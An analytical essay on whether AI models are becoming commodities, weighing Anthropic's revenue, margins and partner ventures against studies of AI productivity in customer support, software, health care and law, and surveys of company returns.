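A *commodity* is a product that buyers choose on price because they see different sellers' versions as interchangeable. If AI models become commodities, most of the profit should go to firms that own the customer relationships and the workflows. Emma Rowand, an analyst at the investment firm Activant Capital, told Barron's that the contest is over "who gets embedded inside the enterprise before the models commoditize".

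The economist David Teece gave the classic account of this problem in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986). An invention needs *complementary assets*, such as manufacturing, distribution and after-sales service, before it can make money. If rivals can easily copy the invention, and somebody else owns complementary assets that are hard to obtain, that owner tends to get the profit. In one of Teece's examples, the British company EMI introduced the CT scanner in the United States in 1973 but had left the business within about eight years, after competitors such as General Electric entered with better sales and service for hospitals.

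Who profits from a model then depends on how quickly rivals can match it and who owns the assets it needs. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that a benchmark lead halves every six to 12 months and adds that *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are narrowing the gap. PitchBook thinks the difficulty of switching products protects a developer for longer. Claude Code, for example, has become part of customers' software testing and compliance procedures, so replacing it involves more than changing the model.

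Teece distinguished generic assets, which many firms can supply, from specialised ones that fit a particular innovation. Knowledge of how one hospital handles prior authorisations in practice is specialised to that hospital, but it would be useful with any good model. Connectors that follow the Model Context Protocol also work with different developers' models. Integration may therefore tie a customer to the integrator but not to the model's developer. Eddie Siegel, Ode's chief technologist, regards the choice between Claude and a rival as only one element of a project. Teece advises an innovator whose product is easily copied to secure the scarce assets before someone else does, and the developers did this when they bought Tomoro, Northslope and Fractional AI.

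The other main argument is that prices are falling. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. If that continues, a bank whose model is already good enough for the job has little reason to pay for a better one and might switch to a cheap open-weight model. This seems right for fixed tasks such as routine letters. It is less convincing for a bank that would give AI harder work if it could, because its current model isn't good enough for that work.

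Profits can hold up when prices fall, because costs fall too. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 "while preserving our margins". In the first half of 2026, the company kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. After also subtracting partner fees and marketing, it kept 66 cents. A seller whose customers could easily switch to an equivalent product would struggle to keep that much.

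There are two reasons to be careful with these margins. Anthropic says demand exceeds its computing power, and even sellers of interchangeable products can charge high prices in a shortage. The margins also exclude research costs. If a lead over rivals fades within a year or so, the cost of training the next model is closer to a running expense than a one-off investment. With research included, Anthropic's operating margin was 8% in the second quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026).

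### Better models or better distribution

Anthropic's stock market filings give quarterly revenue, which is more informative than a *run rate* (recent revenue scaled up to a year). Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 implies a run rate of about $68 billion, nearly twice the $35 billion it recorded over the preceding twelve months. The figures in this table come from ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), with the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026 calculated by subtraction. American rules require audited annual accounts in such filings but allow unaudited interim ones, so the 2026 figures may be unaudited.

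| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Compared with the quarter before | Partner activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | 1.5 times | |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | 2.3 times | Partner network starts in March |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | 2.4 times | Tiers and deployment venture announced |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | 1.5 times | Ode launches under its own name |

Revenue had already more than doubled in the quarter when the partner network began, and growth slowed in the quarter when Ode launched. The partner programmes can't have caused the first jump, and they probably caused little of the second, since consultancies take months to train staff and complete projects. The programmes may add more in 2027.

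The cloud companies have sold Claude for longer. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Sales through them rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). The share had already reached 47% in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (2026), a Chinese article that relays Reuters' reading of a confidential version of the filing. Direct sales must therefore have grown about as fast as cloud sales in early 2026, so better distribution through the clouds doesn't explain the surge.

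More of the growth seems to have come from customers Anthropic already had. It reported a *net revenue retention* of about 900%, which normally means customers from a year ago now spend nine times as much. Total revenue in the third quarter was about 12 times that of a year earlier. If the 900% applies to all customers and to the same period, those customers account for roughly 75% of the third quarter's revenue.

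Forward-deployed engineers can't have worked with most of these customers. Barron's counted about 800 at the two developers combined in November, using LinkedIn profiles and recent acquisitions. In teams of one to five, they could serve 160 to 800 customers at once. Anthropic alone had more than 11,900 customers that had spent at least $100,000 over the previous year. The engineers may still matter a great deal to the 250 or so that spent at least $10 million.

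All of this suggests that better models, and the products built on them, are the main source of Anthropic's growth in 2026. Anthropic credits demand for its models, wider adoption by companies, and products such as Claude Code and Cowork. The revenue figures don't separate the model's contribution from the product's, and customers' own integration work may have made both more useful.

There is less evidence about OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that revenue from companies doubled in the third quarter and now makes up most of the total, compared with about 40% in January. He gave no amounts and credited earlier investments. Barron's links the change to forward-deployed engineers, and OpenAI already had a team of more than 100 before DeployCo existed. But DeployCo was still choosing its first customers after it bought Northslope, so it cannot have contributed much by then.

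Growth at this speed counts against the view that models are already commodities, but it doesn't guarantee future profits. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* (Muppidi and Hirsch) reports that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers have no long-term contract. Anthropic warns investors that customers could switch to cheaper or open-source models. Its own commitments are much harder to escape. They come to about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns of heavy pressure on its margins if demand slows.

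### When suppliers compete with their partners

Cloud companies can earn a lot from distribution. Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Claude sales made through them in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to resellers rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. That increase is 27 times the $100 million Anthropic set aside for the partner network. It also equals about a third of Anthropic's cloud sales in that half-year, so either the cloud companies' share rose sharply or other resellers received a substantial part of the money.

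Amazon, Google and Microsoft also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it. In its filing, Anthropic warns that they can see its prices and could favour their own models. When a customer buys through one of them, Anthropic counts the full payment as revenue and the cloud's fee as a cost. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions. Anthropic replies that accounting rules require this method because Anthropic sets the price and delivers the service. Subtracting the whole $2.7 billion would lower its first-half revenue by about a sixth, which would make little difference to a fourteenfold rise.

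Ode competes directly with the largest consultancies, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture*, although Anthropic calls systems integrators central to its business and aims Ode at mid-sized companies. Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey invested in DeployCo, and Axios suggests cynically that they are helping to fund "their own disintermediation". The three firms may have decided that they would learn more about OpenAI's plans as investors than as competitors.

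The alliances could also strain the consultancies' relations with software companies, according to Fortune's *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini* (2026). Consultancies such as Accenture earn fees for installing those companies' products and now also promote an agent platform that clients might choose instead.

A private equity firm that has invested in Ode or DeployCo may also own a company that needs the integration, and can encourage it to buy. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* calls such portfolio companies a built-in distribution channel. Their purchases are weak evidence that the service would win in open competition.

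Any customer that lets a model supplier's company assess its problems takes a similar risk. DeployCo's engineers have little reason to recommend Claude, an open-weight model or a fix that needs no AI, such as changing a form. Ode has more freedom to choose a rival's model, but Anthropic is one of its founders. The doctors' group could pay an independent firm for the assessment and hire the supplier's engineers only to build the system. It could also insist on owning the connectors and test cases, so it can try another developer's model when prices or quality change.

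## What studies found in customer support, software, health care and law

Suppliers' revenue is evidence that organisations buy AI, but not that it improves their work. Studies that compare workers with and without an AI tool are better evidence of that. In customer support, software, health care and law, most such studies found gains, but the gains were usually smaller in the result the organisation wanted than in the step the tool sped up. This supports the claim that integration limits value. Capability also limited it, because some studies found work that the models of the time couldn't do. Almost none of the studies varied the model and the integration separately.

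### An old model trained on support chats

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 people who gave technical support by chat for a large American business software company. About 1,600 of them got an AI assistant, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. The assistant ran on GPT-3, so the study is outdated on capability, but it is still useful on integration.

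The assistant's supplier had trained GPT-3 further on past support chats. Each chat was labelled with how long it took and whether the worker solved the problem, and the training gave more weight to chats by the best workers. During live chats, the assistant suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Workers could edit or ignore the suggestions.

Only two people ran the training sessions, so members of the same team got the assistant in different months. This allowed Brynjolfsson and colleagues to use a method called *difference-in-differences*:

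effect = (change among workers who got the assistant) − (change over the same months among workers without it)

Suppose a worker goes from solving 2.0 problems an hour to 2.6 after getting the assistant, while colleagues without it go from 2.0 to 2.2. The estimated effect is 0.6 − 0.2, or 0.4 problems an hour. The subtraction removes anything that affected everyone, such as a quiet season.

The effect was 0.30 more problems solved per hour, a 15% rise from 1.97. Chats became 8.5% shorter, and workers handled about 15% more of them per hour, partly by running several at once. Customer satisfaction barely changed. The share of problems solved also stayed close to 82%, so the extra output came almost entirely from handling more chats per hour.

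The least skilled and least experienced workers solved 30% more problems an hour. With the assistant, people two months into the job did as well as people with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The best workers gained little, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Workers also stayed faster than before when software outages made the assistant unavailable, so they had learned something from it.

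A model far weaker than today's was therefore enough for a substantial gain once the supplier had fitted it to the job. But nobody in the study used GPT-3 without the extra training, so we can't tell how much of the 15% gain came from training on support chats. Managers also chose who got the assistant first. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues corrected for this by using the date a worker's team first got access, the estimate rose from 0.30 to 0.55, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

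### Two trials at Alibaba

A randomised trial at Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, found a much smaller gain with a newer model. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed 5,940 first-year support workers for four weeks in January and February 2024. Alibaba gave about half of them, chosen at random, an assistant based on its Qwen models, which it had trained on service chats and order details. At the start of each chat, the assistant drafted a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution.

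Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 8.2%, but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%. Identifying the problem took about 36 seconds of an average chat of nearly eight minutes, so instant diagnosis alone would have saved at most about 8% of the chat. Much of the remaining time can be spent getting a seller or another system to approve the solution.

Customers' ratings rose slightly, by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But the assistant made no measurable difference to the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, which was about 38%. Alibaba hadn't changed its rules on what workers could offer, so even with a better model, workers couldn't have given a refund that the rules forbade. This is some of the clearest evidence in any sector that the organisation's procedures limited the benefit.

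Workers used the assistant's suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using it in every chat would have made chats 4.2% shorter, still about half the reduction in the GPT-3 study. Access to the assistant raised the ratings of the lowest-rated fifth of workers by 0.81 points and lowered those of the highest-rated fifth by 0.28. When the highest-rated workers used it, they spent longer in other customers' chats and answered more slowly. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked, although they didn't randomise how workers divided their attention.

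In August 2024 Alibaba tested an AI agent that conducted chats itself while a worker supervised. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the trial, which covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Only 5.8% of the chats were standard enough for the agent. For workers who had the agent, those chats were 16.8% shorter on average, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower. Across all chats, the time saved was 3.2%, with no significant change in quality.

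This table groups the agent's chats by the four ways they ended and compares each group with similar chats that people handled from start to finish. Because the study randomised only the workers, these comparisons are less certain than the overall results.

| How the chat ended | Share of the agent's chats | Change in length | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35% | −65% | −0.86 |
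| Software passed on a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44% | +19% | Not significant |
| Software passed on a frustrated customer | 9% | +41% | −0.93 |
| The supervisor stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −0.52 |

The agent's capability was a serious limit. It could attempt about one chat in 17 and finished about a third of those without help, or roughly 2% of all chats. The agent is more than two years old, and a current model would probably handle more chats.

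Handing chats over to a person was a separate problem, which Alibaba could reduce without a better model. Software usually detected customers' frustration late in the chat, and by then supervisors tended to send fewer messages and offer fewer solutions. Supervisors who took over earlier did less badly. Wang and colleagues also found that workers who had less routine work to do gave more attention to the customers the agent did not handle, who rated them 0.09 points higher.

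### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Software has more evidence on recent models, but the first good trial found that AI made people slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced open-source programmers completed 246 tasks in large projects they had known for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

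Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

That gap is a good reason to distrust people's reports of their own productivity. In a METR survey published in May 2026, respondents typically said AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

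METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI than without it (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new participants took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long either group took.

METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. As the tools improve, trials of this kind will tend to lose the people and tasks that benefit most from them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Programmers who ran several agents at once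 found it hard to say how long any one task took.

The two trials together are reasonable evidence that AI coding tools became more helpful during 2025, but poor evidence of how much more. They also don't show how much of the improvement came from better models rather than better editors and more practice.

### A company that doubled its output of code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to double the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for checking before it is added to the main program. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code, so its results are closer to a best case than to an average.

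Output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month per active programmer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many, but not all of this came from AI. By comparing programmers who started using AI with co-workers in the same month, He and colleagues estimated that it raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. About 12% came when a programmer first used AI, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods put the average effect at only 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

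The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that staff didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The cost of the tools doesn't look like much of an obstacle. If the 1.46 estimate is right, AI accounted for about 14 of the 44 monthly pull requests, and each of those 14 cost roughly $60 in Claude Code usage, not counting staff time.

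Checking the work was harder to expand. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented less often. The company didn't undo a larger share of its changes, which counts against a sudden collapse in quality. But that figure wouldn't show slower harm, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

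Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Programmers had the same tools in both, so this is one of the few comparisons in which the models stayed roughly the same while the setting changed.

The result is still ambiguous because the newer code also used more modern technology, which the models may handle better. METR's second trial is also weak evidence in the other direction, since its new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including newer and less mature ones, yet saved less time than the original group.

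The study by He and colleagues spans three generations of Claude models. They tried to measure what a better model adds but couldn't, because use of the tools was rising steeply in the same months. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases.

### From code to finished software

Pull requests are an intermediate product, and customers don't benefit until someone releases working software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied the steps from code to release, using data on more than 100,000 programmers who use GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared programmers who took up AI tools with similar ones who hadn't, and counted *commits*, which are saved changes to code. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised commits by 40%. With interactive agents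 added, the total increase was 140%, and with autonomous agents it was 180%.

Releases rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total app use.

They explain the gap by human bottlenecks, and estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number describes how easily one kind of effort can replace the other. At 0 they can't replace each other at all, and output depends on whichever is scarcer. The standard formula for an elasticity of 0.25, with equal weights on the two kinds of effort for illustration, is:

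Y = (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

- *Y* is output.
- *A* is the amount of AI effort.
- *H* is the amount of human effort.

If A and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling A alone raises output to 1.21. Making A unlimited raises it only to 1.26, because H stays the same. Doubling both A and H raises output to 2.

By this formula, a company whose AI writes twice as much code gains little unless its people can also decide what to build, check the code and release it. This strongly supports the claim that integration limits value, but it doesn't show that better models stop mattering. The estimate describes tools that people used mostly for writing code, and a model that could reliably take over testing and release would remove part of the human work that causes the limit. Each newer generation of tools also raised commits further, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau in capability, although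 the software around the models also improved.

### Notes in the consulting room

An *ambient scribe* listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, like the hospital's notes software described earlier. In randomised trials, scribes made doctors' work feel easier, but the evidence that they save time is weaker.

In one trial, Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of working. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review of studies, reports that DAX Copilot lowered scores on a workload questionnaire, which ran from 0 to 400, by 39.9 points and Nabla by 31.7, both statistically significant. Work exhaustion also fell. The doctors knew whether they had a scribe, so some of the improvement could reflect their enthusiasm for it.

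The review also pooled studies of documentation time. The average effect was a small reduction of 0.24 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61, so it is unclear whether scribes save time at all. The results on burnout were more favourable on average, but the range expected in a new setting still included no benefit.

*Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, another 2026 review, describes three randomised trials, some of which probably overlap with those in the first review. In one, scribes cut the time spent on notes by about 9.5%, which would save about 11 minutes a day for a doctor who spends two hours a day on them. Those scribes also made clinically significant errors that doctors had to correct. Exhaustion or burnout fell in the other two trials, and in one of them doctors also spent less time on notes.

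Studies with weaker designs reported larger improvements. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six American health systems, and burnout among those in outpatient clinics fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days. It had no comparison group, so we don't know how much burnout would have changed without the scribes. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a scribe cut clinicians' documentation time by 69% in simulated consultations.

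The drop from 69% in simulations to about 9.5% in practice resembles the drop from commits to releases. The studies used different scribes and measured time differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But low use could by itself produce much of the gap. If a scribe saved 69% whenever a doctor used it, and doctors used it in only one consultation in seven, the average saving would be about 10%. A hospital that wants a larger saving should find out how often its doctors use the scribe, and why they don't use it more, before assuming it needs a better model.

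The errors are partly due to the model's limited capability. A more accurate model would leave doctors with fewer corrections to make, and might eventually justify a lighter check. Until then, the sign-off the hospital requires takes up some of the time the scribe saves.

### A legal product against a general model

Law has the trial that comes closest to directly comparing integration with capability. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which law students did realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their work improved only slightly, and not consistently.

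Schwarcz and other colleagues then tested two possible remedies in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). One was Vincent AI, a product from the legal publisher vLex that retrieves legal sources and adds them to the model's input. The other was o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model without a legal database. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 students at two universities each completed six tasks, such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks with Vincent AI, two with o1-preview and two without AI, assigned at random.

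Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. A second-hand summary on TGStat, a site that indexes Telegram channels, gives productivity gains of 38% to 115% for Vincent AI and 34% to 140% for o1-preview, with AI helping on five of the six tasks. These ranges cover different tasks, so their overlap doesn't prove that the tools were equally good. But if the figures are right, Vincent AI, the specialised product, had no clear overall advantage in productivity.

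Vincent AI seemed to have an advantage in accuracy. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) reports that students who used it produced far fewer *hallucinations*, such as invented cases, than students who used o1-preview, and fewer even than students without AI. We'd expect a tool that supplies real sources to do better than o1-preview, but the comparison with students without AI deserves particular caution because vLex sells Vincent AI.

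The trial therefore supports both sides. A more capable general model improved the quality of legal work, which GPT-4 had mostly failed to do, and it did so without access to a law firm's files or a legal database. That suggests capability had been limiting quality, though the two experiments used different tasks. Access to sources also reduced a kind of error that greater capability hadn't removed. For a lawyer filing a document in court, an invented case can outweigh a lot of saved time.

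However, Vincent AI and o1-preview differed in their models, instructions and interfaces as well as in retrieval. Both date from 2024, and general AI products can now search for sources too. A law firm choosing between a general model and a sector product in late 2026 would need a new comparison. That comparison should test practising lawyers, who may catch errors that students miss and may gain less from help with routine drafting.

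### Separating the model from the integration

To measure the two effects separately, the legal trial would have needed four groups: an older and a newer model, each with and without the same legal database. The benefit of integration for each model would then be:

benefit = quality with the database − quality without it

Suppose the database raises the average mark from 50 to 60 with the older model, and from 65 to 85 with the newer one. Integration then adds 10 marks with the older model and 20 with the newer one, so it becomes more valuable as models improve. If the newer model's mark rose only from 65 to 68, integration would be becoming less valuable. A study that compared only the 50 with the 85 would find a gain of 35 marks but couldn't show how much of it came from the newer model and how much from the database.

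None of the studies above has this design. Most compare a complete product with no AI. Three are partial exceptions. He et al. compared older and newer code, Demirer et al. compared generations of tools, and the legal trial compared two products. The tests of one model in several harnesses come closer, but they use benchmarks rather than people at work.

A company could run the four-group test fairly cheaply, because connectors that follow a common standard can work with several models. It would have to assign the combinations at random and measure the result it wants, such as problems that stay solved. Without such tests, the comparison needed to distinguish between the two claims often appears in this table as "not measured".

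| Sector and study | What the organisation or user connected | Gain | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support: Brynjolfsson and colleagues | GPT-3 trained on support chats, with links to technical documents | 15% more problems solved per hour | GPT-3 without that training |
| Customer support: Ni and colleagues | Assistant trained on chats and order details | Chats 1.1% shorter, repeat contacts unchanged | The effect of giving staff more authority |
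| Customer support: Wang and colleagues | Supervised agent for standard problems | Eligible chats 16.8% shorter, but ratings 0.41 points lower | A more capable agent under the same supervision |
| Software: Becker and colleagues, then METR | General coding tools in programmers' own projects | 19% slower in early 2025, probably faster by early 2026 | Tasks that programmers wouldn't do without AI |
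| Software: He and colleagues | Coding tools across one company | About 1.46 times as many pull requests | The value of the added code, and the effect of each new model |
| Software: Demirer and colleagues | Three generations of coding tools | 180% more commits, 30% more releases | The model apart from the tool around it |
| Health care: trials of ambient scribes | Recording and note-drafting software | Lighter workload, and about 9.5% less note time in one trial | The same scribe with different models |
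| Law: *AI-Powered Lawyering* | A legal database in one product, none in the other | Better work with both | The same model with and without the database |

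## Company results, and why task gains often stop short of profit

Most companies that use AI report little or no effect on productivity or profit so far, though the best-known of these survey results is one of the weakest. Trials in support, software, health care and law, however, mostly found gains for the people doing the work. Poor integration is one possible reason for the difference, but unreliable models, competition that passes the gains on to customers, and lack of time could all produce similar survey results.

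### The 95% figure

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) reported that 95% of organisations were getting zero return from generative AI. It comes from Project NANDA, a group with roots at MIT that builds infrastructure for AI agents. Estrada (2025) covered it for Fortune in *MIT report*, under a headline that 95% of pilots were failing. People now often repeat the claim as 95% of pilots never reaching production.

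Between January and June 2025, the researchers interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. The 95% figure comes from a chart about tools for specific tasks, which shows that 60% of the organisations had investigated such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had implemented one successfully. So a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and the 95% includes the 80% that never ran one.

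The standard for success was also high, because users or executives had to say that the tool had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. A tool that staff used every day for a modest benefit would count as a failure. Journalists misread the result partly because the paper's own summary describes the 5% as tools that "reached production". Its appendix gives a third definition, deployment beyond the pilot with measurable results.

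General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Copilot did much better. Half of the organisations had piloted one and 40% had implemented one. Challapally and colleagues discount this because they think chatbots mainly help individuals and do little for profit. They may be right, but then "zero return" means only that no profit was visible, and the organisations may still have benefited in other ways.

The figures come from individual interviews, not company records. If the chart covers all 52 organisations, 5% is two or three of them. Even in a random sample, three successes out of 52 would be consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 16%. This sample wasn't random, and the researchers acknowledge that organisations willing to discuss their problems may differ from the rest. A lower standard for success also produces very different results. In a survey by S&P Global (2025), a data and research company,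 46% of companies said generative AI had not had a strong positive impact on any of their objectives, while 19% reported such an impact on most of them.

Challapally and colleagues blame tools that don't remember feedback or adapt to a company's work, and they play down model quality as a cause. Yet the people they surveyed rated concern about the quality of the model's output as the second-biggest barrier, after unwillingness to adopt new tools. They reply that the same people are happy with ChatGPT. One lawyer's experience is a good example of a weak product making poor use of a capable model. Her firm had bought a $50,000 contract tool, but she kept going back to ChatGPT for drafting, even though the supplier said its tool used the same underlying technology.

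Failure to learn from feedback is harder to classify as a problem of integration or capability. A supplier can store a client's preferences and add them to the model's input, which is integration. But learning a job from corrections, as a new colleague does, may be beyond current models however good the integration, and Sutskever considers this a basic fault in how they generalise. The study's main diagnosis is therefore partly about capability.

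It also suits the researchers' own project, NANDA. They recommend agents with memory that can connect to one another, name NANDA among the frameworks that will determine which suppliers succeed, and warn that time to act is running out.

### Partner-led and internal projects

The same study is the usual source for the claim that companies do better with outside partners. It found that about 67% of projects with partners reached deployment, compared with about 33% of internal projects. Challapally and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove partners caused the difference.

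A more basic problem with the percentages is that the researchers had no precise count of how many projects companies had started, which they needed to calculate a success rate. One table lists almost the same figures as "% of Deployments", which would normally mean that partners produced two thirds of the successes. The rates also conflict with the earlier chart, in which only a quarter of the organisations that piloted a task-specific tool succeeded with one. If the two success rates were 33% and 67%, the overall rate would be at least 33%. The two calculations probably used different definitions of success.

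Even accurate rates could reflect which projects companies give to partners. Suppose that easy projects succeed 80% of the time and hard ones 20%, whoever does the work. Companies buy tools for common tasks, because suppliers already sell them, and build their own for unusual tasks. If 80% of partner projects are easy and 80% of internal projects are hard, the success rates are:

- Partner projects: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%
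- Internal projects: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%

In this example, partners add nothing, but the gap is as wide as in the study. Challapally and colleagues did find that tools for call summaries, standard documents and repetitive coding tended to succeed, while tools that depended on complex internal rules struggled.

Memory could also distort the comparison. An executive who signed a large contract has a reason to remember the project as a success, which would make projects with partners look more successful than they were. Internal projects could look better too, because staff can start an experiment cheaply and drop it without anyone recording a failure. Nobody knows which effect was larger.

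A "partnership" in this study meant buying an outside tool and developing it further with the supplier, so the result is of little use for judging the certified consultancies in Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner programmes. The study's data on how leaders said they discovered AI products is slightly more relevant. Existing suppliers accounted for 20% of cases and partner referrals or new integrations for 15%, which fits OpenAI's explanation that consultancies already know the companies it wants to reach.

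McKinsey's latest annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), has some evidence in favour of internal work. It reports that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools, as had nearly half of the organisations with the largest gains from AI. Van der Veken, a senior partner, says that many leaders used to assume they needed an outside partner to move quickly, and now ask what they would need to build AI tools themselves. McKinsey earns money as an outside partner, so this remark goes against its interest.

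Only 92 respondents were in the group with the largest gains, and a company that writes its own software may still hire a consultancy. But coding agents improved a lot after the NANDA interviews ended in June 2025. If partners had a real advantage then, better models have probably reduced it.

### What the larger surveys found

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40% of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said their company was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of all respondents said AI had contributed to operating profit, about the same as the 39% in the previous survey, according to IT Brief UK.

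These two results conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different groups. Smaller companies made up nearly two thirds of the sample, and the share of them scaling agents stayed at 22%. If the mix of company sizes was the same in both years, the share across the whole sample rose by only about five percentage points. The profit question also doesn't measure growth in the benefit, since a company whose gain rose from 1% to 4% of profit would answer yes both times. McKinsey does count large gains separately, but the share of respondents who called AI's value significant and put it at 5% of profit or more also stayed at about 6%.

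Consultancies have an interest in such findings, because disappointing results give companies a reason to hire them. One of McKinsey's authors writes that the limiting factor is increasingly an organisation's ability to absorb change, and McKinsey sells help with that. More than a quarter of those who answered questions about their own AI use were middle managers or junior staff, who may not know how AI affects their company's profit. The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* reports that PwC, another consultancy, found that 56% of 4,454 chief executives had got nothing out of their AI investments.

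*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Between November 2025 and January 2026, research teams at three central banks and an Australian university asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. These institutions don't sell AI or advice on installing it.

NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) found that 69% of the companies surveyed used AI, but 89% of executives reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29%. If that average covers every company, the 11% that saw any effect gained about 2.6% on average. Executives who used AI did so for about 1.5 hours a week on average, so most hadn't changed much of their own work.

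Slides from the Bank of England show that the question was about the volume of sales per employee, which misses some of the gains that reach profit. Challapally and colleagues heard of companies that saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending contracts for outsourced customer service and document processing. These savings raise profit without changing sales or the number of employees. Executives would also struggle to notice a 1% effect among everything else that changed sales over three years, so some of the 89% may have had small gains.

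The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Similar forecasts have been inaccurate before. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but only 14% of the 2026 respondents reported a reduction.

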